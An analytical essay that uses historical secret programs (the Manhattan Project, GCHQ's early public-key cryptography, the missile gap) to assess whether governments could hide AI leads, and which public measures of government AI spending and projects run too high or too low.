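About 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went to plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and only 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them. The project used about 0.9 percent of the country's electricity. Such plants would be much harder to hide now than in the 1940s, when nobody could photograph them from space. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* says that keeping the secret from Congress and the press "would be impossible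 today". That is probably too strong, because the Pentagon can still keep its most secret programs from nearly all of Congress.

It's worth working out how large a similar secret could be today. At $7 in every $1,000, the Pentagon's $1 trillion budget could hide $7 billion a year, or $28 billion over four years. Epoch AI puts the cost of a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt, so

$28 billion ÷ $38 billion per gigawatt = 0.74 gigawatts.

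That is less power than the SpaceX site in Memphis uses, even assuming the program spends nothing on staff or electricity. A program could take as large a share of military spending as the Manhattan Project did and still have less computing capacity than a leading AI company.

### Public-key cryptography

A discovery can be easier to hide than a factory because it may need only a few people. For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. By the 1960s, the armed forces were struggling to manage these keys. James Ellis, a cryptographer at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proved in 1970 that people could exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key.

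Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, multiplies them and sends only the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the two primes, which are extremely hard to work out from the product. This is called public-key cryptography, and it is now the foundation of most common internet security protocols, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

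Academics later made the same discoveries in public. The dates come from Ellis's own account, *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*.

| Discovery | Secret paper | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| The general idea | January 1970 | June 1976 |
| The method using two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 |
| A simple way for two people to agree on a key | August 1976, though devised earlier | November 1976 |

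GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead on the idea and more than three years ahead on the best-known method. It kept both secret until December 1997. Ellis explains that cryptographers normally work in closed communities because their work is most valuable when possible enemies know least about it. The work involved only three mathematicians and a handful of internal papers, so no search of inventories, budgets or contracts would have found it.

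But GCHQ got surprisingly little from its lead. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier (1998) argues that the agency had the mathematics but didn't understand its significance. Soldiers mostly communicate within a fixed chain of command, so the agency did not see how useful the method would be to strangers doing business. Its researchers also didn't think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Schneier adds that the first military device to use public-key cryptography came only in the 1980s, after academics had developed the subject in the open. Anyone who learned of Cocks's paper in 1974 and assumed that Britain was already using it would have greatly overestimated Britain's capabilities.

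Whitfield Diffie, one of the academics who published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, accepts GCHQ's claim to have discovered it earlier, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. A director of the NSA had also claimed that the NSA discovered it first, but Schneier wrote in 1998 that outsiders still didn't know whether this was true.

### The missile gap

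In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was building long-range nuclear missiles much faster than the United States was. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), compares the projections in a major intelligence estimate of that period with the number of launchers analysts later established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Intelligence agencies' projection | Air Force projection |
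|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' projection for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, and they had not identified a single launch site when they made it. They knew the Soviets were still testing their first long-range missile, and took this as a sign that the Soviets would deploy it widely. In fact, Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few. The agencies based their projections partly on what one or two factories could produce, which is a poor guide to what a government has chosen to buy. In 1959, CIA analysts also accepted as fact Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boast of mass production.

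The agencies corrected the mistake in 1961 using spies, intercepted communications and satellite photographs. That September they cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department later published. They projected 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that included the true figure of 91. The Air Force disagreed and expected about 250. The new evidence hardly changed the estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, so the agencies had not exaggerated everything.

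Estimates of hidden AI programs could go wrong in the same way. Like the capacity of those Soviet factories, the Nvidia chips with no listed owner show the most that somebody could have built, not whether anybody built it.

Three cases can't show how often governments hide large programs, and no list of cases can include programs that are still secret. The three cases are more useful for asking what a hidden AI program would need.

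### Could a government hide a lead in AI?

Ellis and Cocks worked for the government, and private contractors ran the atomic bomb factories for the Army. By contrast, a handful of companies and research labs built the most powerful known AI systems for their own purposes, and they employ most of the people who have trained such systems. There is no good public count of the specialists working on secret government projects. A government that wanted to compete with the leading companies would probably need to hire hundreds, and their former colleagues would notice. A few dozen could leave unnoticed more easily, and some could do classified work without changing employers.

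Most of the chips are privately owned too. A government could keep a program out of the chip accounts by renting computing from a cloud company, but some people at the company would know that it was using an enormous amount, even if they didn't know why.

The Pentagon also buys AI from the companies it would supposedly be ahead of. In July 2025 it chose OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to develop AI agents, and it later certified Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok for classified systems, according to Toh and Ayoub. The US military reportedly used Claude in its attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic and the Pentagon then fought over whether the company could forbid the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would have had less reason to fight over those terms if it had a better model of its own.

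The Pentagon's purchases of commercial models are only weak evidence against a small, tightly held secret program with a better model. Such a program wouldn't put its model on networks that thousands of people use, so the Pentagon would still need commercial models for ordinary classified work. The purchases are much stronger evidence against a lead that the military could use widely.

Cryptography is a better test, because spy agencies are known to have held secret leads there. On December 2, 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The next day, an official at Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed a new and valid discovery, which the agency had learned of from its American partner through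 classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The official would not say which algorithms it affected.

In the 1970s GCHQ knew something that outside researchers had yet to discover, but in 2026 the companies were informing the government. The NSA may have already known and not wanted to admit it, so this one episode can't rule out a government lead. Still, it isn't what one would expect if the agencies were far ahead in using AI for mathematics.

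On this evidence, it is unlikely that any government has a secret model well ahead of the best company models, though outsiders can't rule it out. A government could get ahead of the public much more easily by using a company's unreleased model.

### Secret uses of public models

A government can have important AI secrets without having the best general-purpose model. It can take a commercially available model, adapt it with data only it has, and use it for a purpose it doesn't want to disclose.

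Much of the value of Project Maven, the Pentagon effort that began with drone video, may lie in its data. Toh and Ayoub report that it now also uses cell phone locations, social media, radar and infrared sensors. A company with a better model but without the military's sensor data might do worse at finding a missile launcher. In another Pentagon project, the software company Applied Intuition plans to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for drone swarms. That project is public, but an agency could easily keep a similar one secret.

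Secret AI projects can be cheap, so leaving them out may distort a count of projects far more than a total of spending. Suppose a public list has 600 AI projects and the government has another 300 secret ones that cost $2 million each. Including them would lengthen the list by 50 percent, but their combined cost would be $600 million, or 0.06 percent of a $1 trillion budget.

Classified systems could also be very capable within a narrow field, which is the most believable version of the claim that hidden work is more advanced. A model adapted to recognize submarines from classified sonar recordings might beat every public model at that task and be no better at anything else. Public tests would miss this advantage, but it wouldn't mean that the government was ahead in AI generally.

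### Why public figures can be too high

Secrecy may not be the largest source of error. In 2011 the official estimate of the cost of American nuclear weapons over ten years was about $200 billion, while another estimate was $700 billion. Wellerstein thought that classification had very little to do with the difference. Most of the programs were public, and people disagreed mainly about how much they would eventually cost. Secrecy may not explain most of the disagreement about AI either.

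AI figures may be too high, partly because officials and contractors can relabel ordinary software as AI when the label attracts money or approval. The pressure to do so is strong now because the Pentagon wants to become an "'AI-first' warfighting force", as Toh and Ayoub note. But if AI projects require extra paperwork or safety reviews, an office has a reason to call its system "analytics" and keep it off the list. Relabeling is therefore most likely to inflate a count when an agency rewards offices for adopting AI and asks few questions about it.

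Counting whole weapons as AI usually changes spending totals more than relabeling software does. About nine tenths of the Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomy was for vehicles. Counting contract ceilings instead of obligations causes an error of similar size. In the latest Brookings count of federal AI contracts, the ceilings were almost 13 times the obligations.

Lists also grow when nobody removes abandoned projects. Suppose an agency starts 100 AI projects a year, each lasts three years, and the agency never deletes an entry. After six years its list has 600 entries, but only 300 of those projects are still running. If the agency also has the 300 secret projects from the earlier example, the number of entries matches the total number of running projects only by coincidence.

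### Which way each record probably errs

The same figure can be too high for one purpose and too low for another, so anyone judging it has to specify what it is being used to measure.

| Record | Used to measure | Probable error | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's 2021 inventory | Military AI projects | Too low | It omits classified work and the operations account |
| Civilian inventories | Growth in AI use | Too high | Agencies may still be adding older systems |
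| Budget categories such as "autonomy" | AI spending | Too high | They include whole drones |
| Line items with AI in the title | AI spending | Too low | Much AI money is under general headings |
| Contract ceilings | AI spending | Far too high | Agencies may never place the orders |
| Obligations from keyword searches | Government AI funding | Probably too low | They omit most grants and secret contracts |
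| Chinese military notices | Military AI purchases | Too low | Secret notices and major weapons are missing |
| Technology companies' capital expenditure | Their AI investment | Too high | It includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing |
| Surveys of AGI projects | Number of projects | Too low | They miss small and stealth projects |
| Data center database | World AI computing | Too low | It omits many small, old and foreign sites |
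| Tests of public models | Best existing AI ability | Too low | Companies have stronger unreleased models |

The judgment that the Pentagon's inventory undercounts AI work is one of the less certain ones. The inventory's 685 entries are budget accounts, and nobody has published how many of them are wrongly listed as AI. But the inventory omits the operations account, which pays for tools the military already uses, and a single listed account can contain several projects. False entries would have to be very common to outweigh the omitted tools, the extra projects and the secret work.

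Keyword searches of contracts are also hard to judge, because they include some contracts that have little to do with AI. Even if a third of the matches were wrong, as in the Chinese military data, the error would probably be smaller than the gap left by American grants. Those grants were worth four times as much as AI contracts, though not all of that money was for AI itself.

Averaging the $7.2 billion of obligations, which is too low, with the $91.8 billion of ceilings, which is too high, doesn't solve the problem. The midpoint, $49.5 billion, is neither what the government has promised to pay nor the most it could pay.
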